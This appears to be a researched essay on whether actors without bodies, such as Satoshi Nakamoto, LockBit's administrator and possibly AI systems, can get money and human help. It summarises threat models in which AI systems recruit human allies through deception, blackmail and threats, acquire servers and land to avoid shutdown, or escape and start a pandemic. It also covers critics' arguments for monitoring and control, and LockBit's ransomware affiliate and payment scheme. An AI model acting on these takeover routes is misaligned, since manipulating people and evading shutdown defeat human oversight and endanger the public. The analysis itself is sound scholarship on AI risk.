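# Pseudonymous and disembodied online actors that acquire money and human help

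## Why it matters whether an actor without a body can get help

A pseudonymous actor is a person or group that deals with others under a lasting name not tied to a known legal identity. The internet has made such actors common. Some have extorted companies, hired workers or gathered followers without meeting the people involved. The best known, Satoshi Nakamoto, released the cryptocurrency Bitcoin and found its first developers through email and forum posts. An actor is also disembodied if others meet it only through a network, and they often cannot tell whether it is one person, a team or a piece of software.

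The last of those possibilities brings the subject into the debate about the risks of artificial intelligence. Software cannot lift a crate, sign a lease in its own name or travel to a warehouse, so it would need people to do these things for it. Some writers on AI think it so clearly could get this help that lacking a body hardly limits it. Others think that most of the world's present safety comes from the difficulty of getting anybody to carry out a plan. People who hide their identities online have worked under much the same handicap for years, so there is a record to consult. "Cooperation" here means any act by another person that serves the actor's aim, whether the actor paid for it, argued for it, lied to get it or forced it.

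### The claim that people would help

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the case in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. He starts from an AI system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more. Drawing on a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training the system takes about 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running it takes about 10^14 operations a second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years of running time. The computers that trained the system could therefore run some 300 million copies of it for a year, a workforce equal to between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. In an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2023) published as *Holden Karnofsky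 on how AIs might take over*, he said that the whole case for alarm goes through even if no AI ever becomes smarter than a human, because developers can copy software and cannot copy people. (He also disclosed there that he is married to the president of Anthropic, an AI developer.)

Having many copies would not by itself protect the AIs in Karnofsky's scenario from being shut down. If people noticed the AIs working against them, they could attack or shut down the few places that hold most of the servers. So the AIs need property where nobody will shut them down, and human allies could help them get it. Karnofsky expects the AIs to recruit these allies through manipulation, deception, blackmail and other threats, or through honest promises to treat them well once the AIs are in charge. The AIs would give their allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money, and ask them to rent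 servers and acquire land. Since the land would officially belong to humans, the authorities would have trouble noticing anything odd. Karnofsky thinks a single AI could begin the same way, by breaking into enough servers to copy itself a few times, finding a few allies and earning money. To an outsider, this would look like some people renting computers to trade on financial markets.

Karnofsky calls the details speculative, and he stipulates that the AIs are hostile and coordinate with one another. He gives no example of an AI recruiting anyone. He argues instead by analogy that if a vast population of skilled humans on another planet set out to bring down civilization using only the internet, people on Earth ought to worry. That may be right, but the analogy doesn't resolve a problem with the step about property. An ally who holds the title to a building can sell it, stop paying the electricity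 bill or call the police. The arrangement that hides the AI from the authorities also makes it dependent on its helper, and Karnofsky says little about what would keep the helper loyal beyond the threats and promises used to recruit him.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argue for a similar conclusion and cite real precedents. "Humans have hands," Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and an AI that can get a human to do a task is physically as capable as that human. The simplest method is to pay. In earlier years, they say, they might have suggested that an AI could get the money by guessing a bank password or stealing poorly secured cryptocurrency. They no longer need to guess, because the investor Marc Andreessen has already given $50,000 in bitcoin to a chatbot called Truth Terminal. Horowitz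 and Andreessen (2024) confirm this in *Truth Terminal*.

What had happened was that an account run by a chatbot received money. That the chatbot could hire a pair of hands, and that some of its followers would run errands for it as a joke, are the authors' inferences from its funds and its audience; the passage reports no errand. Their online supplement, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, adds several further precedents, and these differ a good deal in what they can support:

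- Crime bosses have run their empires from prison. They show that a person can command others without being present, but such a boss had an organization before his arrest and a reputation for violence that his subordinates knew at first hand.
- Users protested in large numbers when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model with a habit of flattering them. This is good evidence of attachment, which surprised some of OpenAI's own researchers. A complaint to a company costs the person who makes it very little, though, and the model had not asked for one.
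- Language models planned an interactive storytelling event and invited people to it. Here the software did organize a gathering, on a small scale and for a purpose that nobody had reason to resist.
- Hundreds of people turned up for a Halloween parade that did not exist, because of text that a language model had produced. The model had no aim that the crowd served, so the episode shows how easily false information moves people and says less about cooperation.

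Yudkowsky and Soares use these cases to argue against the belief that software on a server is sealed off from the physical world. They only need to show that such help is possible, so one case of each kind is enough. The cases do refute the belief, but they don't show how often such help comes, how much of it an actor can get, or whether it continues once the helper has something to lose.

### Capability and power

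In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which arguments about superhuman AI tend to conflate. Capability is what a system can do at a task, while power is what it can bring about in the world, which also depends on access, resources and other people. A program might write a flawless contract and still have no standing to sign it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can limit capability for long, and they want policy to focus on power, using methods institutions already know, such as audits, monitoring, and permissions no wider than a job requires.

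*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) applies the same distinction to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Much of the book tells the story of a fictional AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus reads the story as a list of points where somebody could have stopped Sable. AI companies and laboratories could have better security. Cheap, fast language models could search a more advanced system's memories, emails and social media posts for signs of malice. Sable would also face billions of humans, and perhaps billions of other capable AI agents, who do not want any single agent to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to keep those other agents on the human side, and that the agents might collude with one another. Kraus answers that aligning them may be easier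 than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose, and need not be perfect to prevent collusion on that scale.

A third group of critics, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that power lies on a continuum, from agents with none to agents that could easily take over the world. They place Microsoft somewhere in the middle because nobody could simply switch it off, but it could not conquer humanity either. They expect AIs to pass through that middle range slowly enough for people to notice problems and correct them. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and have a commercial interest in this conclusion. Their example is still useful for a reason they do not discuss, which is that a corporation has no body either. It acts through employees who want their salaries, suppliers who trust its invoices and courts that enforce its contracts, all of whom know its legal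 name. An anonymous program would have to find substitutes for all of that.

Part of the dispute is about how well human institutions would hold up against AI. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, complain that writers who speculate about human-level AI treat it as a kind of universal solvent that will simply dissolve those institutions. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a mind far better than ours would win by methods nobody has thought to guard against, much as Aztec warriors had no defence prepared against guns. The record of people who hid their identities can show how well banks, employers and ordinary caution have held up against opponents of human ability, the level Karnofsky assumes, but it can't settle whether they would hold up against a far better mind.

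### Rulers, helpers and consent

An older idea in political thought, that nobody rules alone, underlies the dispute over capability and power. Étienne de La Boétie, a French magistrate, made the case for it in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1550. He tells a tyrant's subjects that the tyrant has two eyes, two hands and one body, like any of them, and that they themselves lend him the eyes that spy on them and the hands that beat them. They don't need to fight him, La Boétie argues, because he will fall like a great statue that has lost its base if they stop supporting him. They seldom do so because a handful of favourites profit from the tyrant, several hundred people profit from the favourites, and several thousand more profit from those several hundred.

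Hannah Arendt's *On Violence* (1970) defines power as belonging to a group that acts together and lasting only as long as the group does. A person "in power" is someone whom others have empowered. Arendt argued that even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. The one development she thought might change this was an army of robot soldiers, which would let one man at a push button destroy whomever he pleased. The American political scientist Gene Sharp based a manual for resistance on the same idea. *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) traces a ruler's power to sources such as labour, skills, material resources and the means of punishment, and argues that each depends on people who obey and could refuse. Their reasons for obeying, it says, include habit, fear, moral duty, self-interest, identification with the ruler and indifference.

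If the theory holds for software, an AI depends on human helpers for whatever it does beyond its own servers, and those helpers can stop helping. That would be a strong check, and it would not weaken as the AI got better at chess or chemistry. But the check works only under certain conditions. Helpers have to know whom they are serving. A courier who believes he works for a delivery firm cannot decide to stop obeying an AI, because he does not know he is obeying one. Helpers also have to be hard to replace. An employer who can offer the same small task to thousands of strangers can still get it done if most of them decline. The check also depends on how many helpers the aim requires. La Boétie and Sharp were writing about the government of whole peoples, which takes armies and tax collectors. The supplement by Yudkowsky and Soares suggests that a superintelligence might need only a couple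 of assistants with access to a biological laboratory. If it found them, everyone else's refusal would offer no protection.

Automation may also weaken the check. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states serve their citizens largely because they depend on them for labour, taxes and soldiers, and because human officials apply the rules with some discretion. If AI took over these functions, states would be less bound to serve their citizens. *Liberty by Design* likewise argues that most soldiers would refuse an order to fire on civilians, which limits what a commander can attempt, and that a fully automated force would remove this limit. Both arguments concern institutions that replace their own people, not strangers recruiting online. But they matter for how long the evidence about hidden actors will stay useful, because all of those actors' successes and failures so far came when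 almost any physical task needed a human.

### Money, keys and agents

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions such as posting, paying or hiring over many steps. A plain chatbot returns text that a person has to act on, whereas an agent needs a person only for what its tools can't do.

Payment used to require an identifiable person, because a bank account needs a named owner. Cryptocurrency, money recorded on a ledger that many computers maintain together, has changed this. A wallet holds a private key, a secret number that lets its holder move the coins at a particular address. To make a payment, the wallet uses the key to produce a digital signature. The computers that maintain the ledger test whether the signature fits the address and, if it does, record the transfer without checking who signed. Software can therefore hold money in the same sense as a person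 can, provided it keeps the key secret. Secrecy can be hard to ensure, because whoever runs the server an agent runs on may be able to copy the key, and anyone with a copy can empty the wallet.

Few landlords accept cryptocurrency, so a holder who wants ordinary money, goods or services has to find someone who will exchange them for coins, known as an off-ramp. Large exchanges are off-ramps, but "know your customer" (KYC) rules require them, like banks, to verify their clients' identities. A program has no passport, but it can borrow a person's, forge one, or look for a trader who does not ask for one.

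Escrow helps strangers trade when neither trusts the other enough to go first. The buyer gives the payment to a third party, who holds it until the buyer accepts the work and usually settles any dispute. This lets people do business without knowing each other's names, but they still have to trust the third party, who can steal the payment.

### Four questions to ask of each case

The claim that an actor without a body can or cannot get help is too vague to test against the record, but four narrower questions can be tested.

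It matters whether the actor got money, how much it got, and how. A gift from one rich admirer is weak evidence that another attempt would succeed, while steady income from customers or victims suggests a method that others could copy.

An actor's money matters for what it can buy, such as labour, computers or a building. A fortune in coins is worth much less than its valuation if nobody will exchange them, or if they would lose most of their value once the owner began to sell.

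We need to know whether people acted on the actor's behalf and, if so, what they did, how many took part, what they gave up and what they thought they were doing. Sharp's list of motives is useful here because a follower who identifies with a cause will do different things from a contractor who wants fifty dollars, and will stop for different reasons.

A company can sue a contractor who takes the fee and disappears, and a gang can send someone to his house. An actor with no legal name and no body has neither remedy at hand, so to hold helpers to a bargain it must rely on escrow, the prospect of further payments, its reputation, or a threat that the helper believes. The helper has a similar problem, because if the money never comes, there is nobody to sue.

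## Satoshi Nakamoto and the first Bitcoin developers

Between 2008 and 2011, Satoshi Nakamoto got a group of skilled programmers to help him build a currency, Bitcoin, although he had no payroll, no office and no legal name that anyone could check. (Writers usually say "he", but the name could belong to a woman or to several people.) About every ten minutes, one of the computers that keep Bitcoin's ledger, called a "miner", wins a guessing contest, adds a block of payments to the ledger and collects newly created coins, at first 50 per block. Satoshi needed other people to run the software, and a few to improve it, before his coins could be worth anything.

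### Finding people who already wanted it

In August 2008 Satoshi emailed Adam Back and Wei Dai, two researchers whose earlier ideas he had built on. He told Dai he was writing to check a citation. The philosophers Bailey and Warmke, in *What Satoshi Did*, suspect that he was really recruiting, since the email also included a summary of his paper and a link to the draft. If so, the attempt failed, because Dai was not particularly interested, according to the introduction to the *Wei Dai/Satoshi Nakamoto 2009 Bitcoin emails*.

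On 31 October Satoshi posted the nine-page paper to a cryptography mailing list, some of whose subscribers had wanted a working form of electronic cash for decades. The first reply, from a programmer named James Donald, welcomed the aim but objected that the system would not cope with many users. Satoshi announced the software on the same list in January 2009. Blockworks notes that he posted about it five weeks later on the forum of the P2P Foundation, a group that promotes peer-to-peer technology. Bailey and Warmke point out that he changed his pitch to suit the audience. He told the cryptographers about electronic cash and its fixed supply, and told the P2P Foundation's readers that they would no longer have to trust a central bank.

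Hal Finney, a cryptographer on the mailing list, was the most useful early convert. Some years before, he had built a forerunner of Bitcoin's guessing contest. He defended the design against other subscribers, tested the software in its first days and received the first Bitcoin payment, ten coins from Satoshi. He also gave a reason for joining that had nothing to do with who Satoshi was. He imagined that Bitcoin became the world's main payment system and its coins were together worth as much as all household wealth, which he put at between $100 trillion and $300 trillion. With 20 million coins, each would be worth about $10 million. Making a coin then cost a few cents of computer time, so the payoff would be about 100 million to one, and the bet was good unless the odds against success were even longer. A few days later Satoshi echoed him, suggesting that it might make sense to get some coins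 in case the idea caught on.

Satoshi sought help from a very small group of people, many of whom had worked on the problem for years. Even so, one of the two experts he approached privately showed little interest, and by July 2009 Satoshi was telling another helper that Finney was no longer active. A stranger making an unfamiliar request to the general public would probably do much worse.

### What Satoshi asked Malmi for

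The other helper was Martti Malmi, a second-year student at Helsinki University of Technology, who had written to offer help. Malmi kept their correspondence private until February 2024, when he submitted it as evidence in a London trial. Fortune (2024) reported that it was 120 pages long, and Bitcoin Archive's *Satoshi ↔ Martti Malmi Correspondence* contains 260 messages.

In his first reply, on 2 May 2009, Satoshi asked Malmi to write material for the project, which needed a website and a list of answers to common questions. Satoshi did not consider himself much of a writer. Malmi sent a draft two days later. Satoshi checked so little about his new helper that he mistakenly gave the editing rights to a different account, and Malmi had to explain that it belonged to another man who had also offered to help.

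Over the following year Malmi set up and moved the website, ran the forum and wrote code. He added the features that let Bitcoin start with Windows and run in the background, which Satoshi considered essential because they would keep more computers on the network. He also made an installer. Other volunteers translated the site and the program, and one, Laszlo Hanyecz, made a Mac version.

In early 2010, Satoshi and Malmi worked together to fix a fault that made Malmi's copy of the program repeatedly fill his computer's memory and crash. Satoshi suggested switching off parts of the program one at a time, and Malmi found the part responsible and sent back logs. After several rounds, Satoshi traced the fault to a comparison between a 32-bit number and a 64-bit number that could never be equal, which kept the program in an endless loop. He sent a correction on 5 March, and Malmi replied the same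 day that it worked. They could judge the fix by whether the crashes stopped, without knowing anything about each other.

Satoshi took some care over his volunteers. He thanked Malmi by name in the notes to version 0.2, and he approved Malmi's proposal to give the translators their own accounts because it would give them "a little sense of ownership and responsibility". But he did not supervise them closely. In the spring of 2010 he stopped reading his email for about six weeks. When he came back, he congratulated Malmi, who had reorganized the forum, added a page of businesses that took bitcoins and made the first sale through an exchange service he was building.

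### The cash in the post

In July 2009, Satoshi told Malmi that he knew of donors, but that their wish to stay anonymous made it hard to do anything with their money. In June 2010, he wrote that he might be able to get the project some cash through the mail, and asked whether Malmi would receive it and act as treasurer. The next day he reported an offer of $2,000 and asked for a postal address. Malmi gave his own, and Satoshi asked him to keep the envelope's origin private.

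In mid-July Satoshi was still asking whether the donation had arrived, and wondering how to ask the donor politely. It eventually did. CryptoSlate's *Never-before-seen Satoshi Nakamoto emails add several details to Bitcoin's origin lore* puts the donation at $3,600, of which $1,000 went to support Malmi's exchange. The remaining $2,600 would have covered the website's running costs for years, since Malmi had put them at roughly $15 a month.

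Receiving the cash was the only job in the correspondence that required a physical person, or at least a postal address. Satoshi gave it to Malmi, whose name and address he knew, though Malmi did not know his. Satoshi could not have recovered the money if Malmi had kept it, but the sum was small enough to risk, and he had a year of Malmi's work to judge him by.

### The bug of August 2010

Gavin Andresen, a programmer in Massachusetts, joined the project in mid-2010. He first built a website that gave bitcoins to anyone who asked, then sent Satoshi corrections to the code. He was one of the developers working on Bitcoin during its first emergency.

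On 15 August a block appeared containing a payment that created about 184 billion bitcoins, in a system that was supposed never to have more than 21 million. The software should have rejected the payment, because it checked that no single output was negative and that the outputs together did not exceed the coins paid in. But it stored these amounts as signed 64-bit integers, counted in hundred-millionths of a bitcoin, which can hold at most about 92 billion bitcoins. Someone had made a payment with two outputs, each just under that limit. Both were positive, so they passed the first check, but their sum exceeded the limit and wrapped around to a small negative number. This was less than the amount paid in, so the payment passed the second check too.

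Another programmer, Jeff Garzik, pointed out the strange block on Bitcoin's forum within a couple of hours. Satoshi asked people to stop mining, and roughly five hours after Garzik's post he released a corrected version that rejected any output, or total of outputs, above 21 million coins. He could not install it on anybody else's computer. Computers running the new version rejected the bad block and everything after it, and began a new branch from the block before. Bitcoin software accepts the valid branch containing the most work, so the outcome depended on how much computing power switched to the new version. The corrected branch overtook the old one the next day, 53 blocks after the bad block, and computers still running the old software then switched to it automatically.

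Strangers had good reasons to install the fix. Their own holdings would have been worthless if the 184 billion unexpected coins had remained in the currency. The change was only a few lines long, and any programmer could read it. Miners who stayed on the old branch also risked losing whatever they earned there. It probably helped that Satoshi had written the program and had a record of good corrections, but upgrading would have been wise even for someone who thought he was a fraud.

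### The handover

Andresen received the right to change the code in October 2010. In December Satoshi released his last version of the software. Bailey and Warmke report that in this version he replaced his own copyright notice with one in the name of the "Bitcoin developers". A week later Andresen took over managing the project. In his last message to Malmi, on 22 February 2011, Satoshi passed on the password to the project's mailing list. That April, according to Bitcoin Archive's *Final email from Satoshi to Malmi* (2011), he told the developer Mike Hearn that he had "moved on to other things" and that Bitcoin was in good hands. He also gave Andresen the cryptographic key for sending security warnings to every user.

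Bitcoin carried on without Satoshi, which suggests that the helpers had been serving the project more than the person. Satoshi had made this easy. Helpers did not have to take his word for much, because anyone could read the code and run it to check his claims. Open code protects people only if somebody reads it closely, as a contributor known as "Jia Tan" later showed by hiding a backdoor in a widely used program. The network paid miners directly in coins, so their stake did not depend on Satoshi keeping a promise. Anyone who lost interest could leave, as Finney did, having given up only some spare time.

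Helpers also had little to fear from the law, or believed so. When Satoshi advised against translating the website into Finnish, in case it weakened the argument that the service was meant for people in other countries, Malmi replied that he was doing nothing illegal, even with his exchange. Satoshi was more cautious and made Malmi delete a line telling readers to consider bitcoins an investment. He called that a dangerous thing to say, though he did not mind if readers reached the conclusion themselves.

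All this limits what we can learn from the case about other hidden actors. Satoshi never asked anyone to break a law or hurt someone, and the only secret he asked Malmi to keep in these exchanges was a donor's. An actor whose helpers would reject its aim if they understood it could not publish that aim and invite them to inspect it. Bailey and Warmke argue that Satoshi had considerable informal influence over Bitcoin's users until he left. That may well be true, but nobody knows how far users would have followed him, because he never used his influence for anything they had reason to oppose.

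### How Lerner counted the coins

Satoshi also became, on paper, one of the richest people in the world. The evidence comes mainly from Sergio Demian Lerner, an Argentine researcher who first estimated in 2013 that a single early miner had collected about a million bitcoins. His fullest argument, published on his blog, Bitslog (2019), relies on details that the original software left in every block.

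A miner's program guesses by putting a number called the nonce into the block, running the block through a scrambling function and checking whether the result falls below a target. If it doesn't, the program adds one to the nonce and tries again. When the nonce runs out, after about 4.3 billion guesses, the program adds one to a second counter, the ExtraNonce, and starts again. Both numbers stay in the finished block, where anyone can read them.

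Lerner noticed that the original program did not reset the ExtraNonce after finding a block, so the counter kept climbing until the miner restarted the program, which set it back to zero. On a chart of ExtraNonce against block number, each miner's blocks therefore form a rising line. Most of these lines have a similar, gentle slope. One set rises much more steeply, and whenever a line in that set breaks off, another begins from zero. Lerner concluded that the steep lines all belonged to one miner, whom he named "Patoshi". He counted about 22,000 Patoshi blocks among the first 50,000, which cover January 2009 to April 2010. At 50 bitcoins a block, that makes about 1.1 million bitcoins.

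He then found a second mark that did not depend on the slopes. The last byte of a nonce can take any value from 0 to 255, but in Patoshi's blocks it was always between 0 and 9 or between 19 and 58. Those 50 values are about a fifth of the range, so chance should have put about 10,000 of the first 50,000 blocks there. In fact there were some 27,700. If *Q* is the number of blocks, in thousands, from a miner who used only those values, and a fifth of all the other blocks landed there by luck, then

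*Q* + (50 − *Q*) / 5 ≈ 27.6

which gives *Q* ≈ 22, the same number as the slopes.

Lerner's third test compared block timestamps. Miners stamp each block with the time on their own computer, and because clocks disagree, a block sometimes has an earlier time than the one before it. This almost never happens when the same computer mined both blocks. Lerner found 694 such reversals in the first 50,000 blocks. Patoshi mined 43 per cent of those blocks, so if Patoshi's blocks had come from many separate machines, very roughly 130 of the reversals should have fallen between two of them, but none did.

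BitMEX Research, the research arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, recounted the blocks of 2009 and was less sure than Lerner. It agreed with him up to August, but after that the slopes varied widely and had large gaps between them. It therefore classed 4,553 of the 19,368 blocks it had assigned to the miner as weak allocations. Leaving those out gives about 740,000 bitcoins, though BitMEX Research thought 600,000 to 700,000 might be a better estimate and described its method as neither robust nor scientific. The estimates differ partly because Lerner's count runs four months further. Lerner also objects that BitMEX Research missed the nonce pattern, which he considers the strongest evidence. According to the Bitcoin Archive's summary, a later peer-reviewed paper by Maria Oskarsdottir and Jacky Mallett of Reykjavik University also found anomalies in the nonces. It is hard to doubt that there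 was one dominant miner, and Lerner's figure of 1.1 million seems more likely to be right than the lower one, though the later months are less certain.

Satoshi is the obvious candidate for that miner, because few people were mining in 2009 and the pattern starts with the very first block. Block 9, which supplied the coins that Satoshi sent to Finney, also fits the pattern, but BitMEX Research notes that it sits in a run of only 11 blocks. Lerner concedes in *The Patoshi Mining Machine* (2020) that the link depends on unsigned emails and will never be certain.

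### A fortune that bought almost nothing

Lerner found that the coins from 99.9 per cent of the Patoshi blocks had never been spent, compared with 10 per cent for other miners' blocks. The rest is about 22 blocks, or 1,100 coins, including the ten coins that went to Finney. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, told Roberts (2024), for *Bitcoin's black swan event*, that the hoard totalled 1.124 million bitcoins and had not changed over time. Roberts valued it at $75 billion or more.

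The coins were worth far less while Satoshi was recruiting. In the spring of 2010 Malmi sold 10,000 of them for 20 euros. At that price 1.1 million bitcoins would have brought 2,200 euros, less than the donor sent in cash, even if anyone had wanted that many. Satoshi therefore did not attract his helpers by being rich. By the time he left, a bitcoin cost more than $1.50 and the hoard was worth well over a million dollars, but there is no sign that he ever used it to hire anyone or buy anything of note.

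Nobody knows why the coins have not moved. Satoshi may be dead, or he may have lost or thrown away the keys, although he once told forum users never to delete a wallet. He may have been protecting Bitcoin, since Bailey and Warmke argue that selling would have weakened its claim to have no leader. Or he may have feared that a sale would expose him. Roberts thinks Satoshi is unlikely ever to reveal himself because doing so would attract criminals, cranks and tax inspectors. Any large sale would also have to pass through exchanges that check identities, and the whole market would be watching. Seth Ginns, an investor whom Roberts interviewed, guesses that Satoshi has other early wallets that nobody has connected with him. If so, he could have lived comfortably without touching the wallets already linked to him.

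The ledger looks the same whether the founder lost his keys or dares not sell. If he dares not sell, that is evidence that a fortune is hard to use without a name attached, but if the keys are gone, we learn nothing about what a hidden owner can do with a fortune.

### Who he was

The London trial at which Malmi gave evidence concerned Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist who had long claimed to be Satoshi. In March 2024 the judge, Mr Justice Mellor, ruled that Wright was not Satoshi. In his written judgment that May, he found that Wright had lied extensively and forged documents to support the claim. Others have proposed candidates who deny being Satoshi. An HBO film of October 2024 named the developer Peter Todd, and Benjamin Wallace's book *The Mysterious Mr. Nakamoto* (2025) looks closely at James Donald, who was the first to answer Satoshi on the mailing list. Roberts favours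 Nick Szabo, another designer of electronic money, working with Finney. The best proof would be a digital signature made with one of the keys to the earliest coins, and none of these men has produced one.

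## LockBit and the recruitment of ransomware affiliates

The ransomware group LockBit recruited close to 200 partners, and the man who ran it did not tell them his name. Unlike Satoshi's helpers, who had little reason to fear the law, these partners were doing work that could send them to prison. Ransomware is software that scrambles the files on a victim's computers so that the attackers can demand money for a decryptor, the program that restores them. Many gangs also copy the files first and threaten to publish them on a "leak site" if the victim refuses to pay.

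LockBit sold ransomware as a service. In this kind of business, an operator supplies the software, websites and brand, while outside partners, called affiliates, pick the victims, attack them and usually negotiate the ransom. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian National with Developing and Operating LockBit Ransomware* summarizes an indictment unsealed in May 2024. The indictment alleges that LockBit attacked more than 2,500 victims in at least 120 countries and extracted at least $500 million from them. The administrator allegedly received at least $100 million, which fits the 20 per cent cut that LockBit advertised. Prosecutors have yet to prove these allegations at trial.

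### Advertising for partners

LockBit began advertising on Russian-language crime forums in January 2020. *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, by Gray, Manatova and colleagues, quotes an early post in which the administrator claimed to care about the quality of his affiliates, not their number, and promised that they would set the ransom themselves and receive it in their own wallets. A US government advisory of June 2023 lists that promise among the methods that attracted affiliates to LockBit.

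The administrator, who posted as "LockBitSupp", was unusually fond of publicity. He gave interviews, ran a contest for ideas to improve the software, and offered $1 million, later $10 million, to anyone who could discover his identity. He also offered $1,000 to anyone who got a tattoo of the LockBit logo. Trend Micro's *LockBit Attempts to Stay Afloat With a New Version* puts his spending on tattoos at $20,000, enough for about twenty people, though some forum members complained that they got the tattoo and were never paid. The tattoos are a rare instance of LockBitSupp paying strangers for a physical act. His affiliates worked at computers, so their cooperation is much better evidence about recruiting remote partners than about hiring people for physical tasks.

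Affiliates worked with LockBit through a website called the control panel. There they could generate a copy of the ransomware for a particular victim by choosing options from a menu, and then negotiate with that victim in a private chat room. *Ransomware Inc. The Business Model Behind LockBit's Millions* (Vojtáš, 2025) compares the panel to the software sales teams use to track customers. The panel recorded each victim's website, expected revenue and payment status, and showed whether the victim had read the latest message. This design reduced the skill recruits needed and let them work for LockBit without meeting LockBitSupp or learning anything about him.

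Affiliates who joined LockBit before 2024 paid thousands for admission, according to the UK National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*. In December 2024, when the group was short of partners, it opened a simplified "lite" panel to anyone who paid $777, and its advertisement promised recruits a Lamborghini. The lite panel issued 3,693 invitations, and about 73 people registered. If they had all paid, the fees would have totaled $56,721. Gray and colleagues could find only $9,449 on Bitcoin's ledger, partly because many recruits used Monero, a cryptocurrency much harder to trace, and perhaps because LockBit waived some fees.

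The fee was therefore never going to raise much money. It may have kept out the merely curious, but police and researchers could also pay $777. Trellix's *Inside the LockBit's Admin Panel Leak* reports that vx-underground, a group that collects and studies malicious software, had used the lite panel to generate test copies. LockBit still sorted recruits after they joined, with labels such as "newbie", "scammer" and "verified". Only five of the 75 accounts were labelled "verified", and all five belonged to affiliates who collected at least one ransom.

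### Who holds the ransom first

Suppose a victim agrees to pay $1 million. The victim sends the full sum to the affiliate's own Bitcoin address, and the affiliate then sends $200,000 to an address that LockBit controls and has set aside for that victim. Once this commission arrives, the administrator joins the chat and delivers the decryptor. The affiliate keeps $800,000, from which he has to cover his own costs. Trend Micro reports that if he leaves the negotiating to LockBit, its share rises to between 30 and 50 per cent, which would leave him with $500,000 to $700,000.

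In many other ransomware services, the victim pays the operator, who is supposed to pass on the affiliate's share. On a $1 million ransom, an affiliate who has already done all his work must trust someone he cannot name or sue to send him $800,000. LockBit instead let the affiliate collect the ransom and then send the operator his $200,000. The operator was well placed to wait because only he could produce the decryptor. An affiliate who kept the commission could not give the victim what the victim had paid for, and he could expect to lose his account. If he hoped to collect even one more ransom of that size through LockBit, he would be giving up a future $800,000 for an extra $200,000 now. Gray and colleagues traced 18 ransoms on the ledger and found that the commission followed each one within 24 hours and averaged about 20 per cent.

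An operator who withholds the decryptor has much less control over an affiliate when the victim is paying to keep stolen files private, because the affiliate has his own copy of them. ITPro's *No honor amongst thieves, as hacker betrays his own gang* describes an affiliate of a newer group, The Gentlemen, who used the group's software and negotiating channels to attack more than two dozen organizations. According to the security firm CloudSEK, this affiliate, who called himself Azazel, set up his own leak site and kept the proceeds. An affiliate can also take a victim with him when he changes operators. Trellix found that one affiliate, "BaleyBeach", told a company in April 2025 that RansomHub, the service he had been using, had closed and that he now worked with LockBit. He added that the company would really be paying him and his associates, since only they had its data.

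Victims who paid had to trust both LockBit and the affiliate. LockBit would decrypt a few files free to prove it could, but victims had to pay in full before receiving the decryptor and could not check whether the gang had deleted the stolen data. The National Crime Agency found numerous cases in which the decryptor failed and neither LockBit nor the affiliate helped. It also found that LockBit did not routinely delete the data of victims who had paid.

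### How ALPHV kept the Change Healthcare ransom

An operator that collects the ransom first can keep the affiliate's share, as ALPHV, a rival service also known as BlackCat, appears to have done in 2024. That February an affiliate attacked Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group that processes medical claims and payments across the United States. UnitedHealth paid a ransom of $22 million in bitcoin, as its chief executive, Andrew Witty, confirmed to the US Senate in May. In early March an affiliate calling himself "notchy" complained on a crime forum that ALPHV had taken the money, suspended his account and emptied the wallet. ALPHV then put up a notice claiming that police had seized its website. The National Crime Agency, whose name was on the notice, denied any involvement, and ALPHV closed down.

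At an 80/20 split, ALPHV owed its affiliate $17.6 million. To earn that much from its 20 per cent commission without cheating affiliates, the group would have needed another $88 million in ransoms. The FBI had already disrupted it in December 2023, so its operators had reason to doubt that it would last long enough. A reputation for paying affiliates is useful to operators only while they expect to keep working under the same name, and even then they may not value it much if they can disappear and return under a new brand.

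The operator had cheated its affiliate, Notchy, who had no legal recourse but claimed that he still had the stolen data. In April RansomHub threatened to publish Change Healthcare's files unless someone paid a second ransom, although UnitedHealth had already paid as agreed.

### Operation Cronos

LockBit's affiliates had reasons to distrust it before the police acted against it. In September 2022 a disgruntled developer leaked the program that generated its ransomware, which let anyone imitate the group. Trend Micro, which was working with the National Crime Agency, found that during 2023 LockBit listed invented victims on its leak site and claimed to have published data that nobody could download. Affiliates have little leverage over victims if the threat to publish stolen data is empty. LockBit's staff sometimes took weeks to answer questions, and in late 2023 the group forbade affiliates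 to give victims discounts of more than 50 per cent, although it had once promised they could set their own terms.

In January 2024 a man calling himself "michon" took LockBitSupp to arbitration on XSS, one of the main Russian-language crime forums. He said he had supplied access to a company that later paid a ransom, and that LockBitSupp had refused to pay him. Michon had not agreed terms in advance, and onlookers were doubtful at first, but they turned against LockBitSupp after reading the private chat logs and his contemptuous replies. The arbitrator ordered LockBitSupp to pay michon 10 per cent of the ransom within 24 hours. XSS banned LockBitSupp as a scammer on 30 January, and Exploit, another large forum, also banned him. The bans kept him from advertising to the forums' members, though the forums had no way to force him to pay.

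Three weeks later an international police operation, Cronos, took over LockBit's systems. According to Gray and colleagues, the police seized 34 servers and 1,000 decryption keys and arrested two affiliates. LockBit soon had a new leak site, but the police also used what they had found to frighten its affiliates. TechRadar's *LockBit registered nearly 200 "affiliates" over the past two years* reports that the police found 187 affiliates registered on the panel, a count that the National Crime Agency later raised to 194. In a message addressed to each affiliate by user name, the police said that they had his chats and the details of his victims, that he could thank LockBitSupp's "flawed infrastructure" for this, and that they might be in touch very soon.

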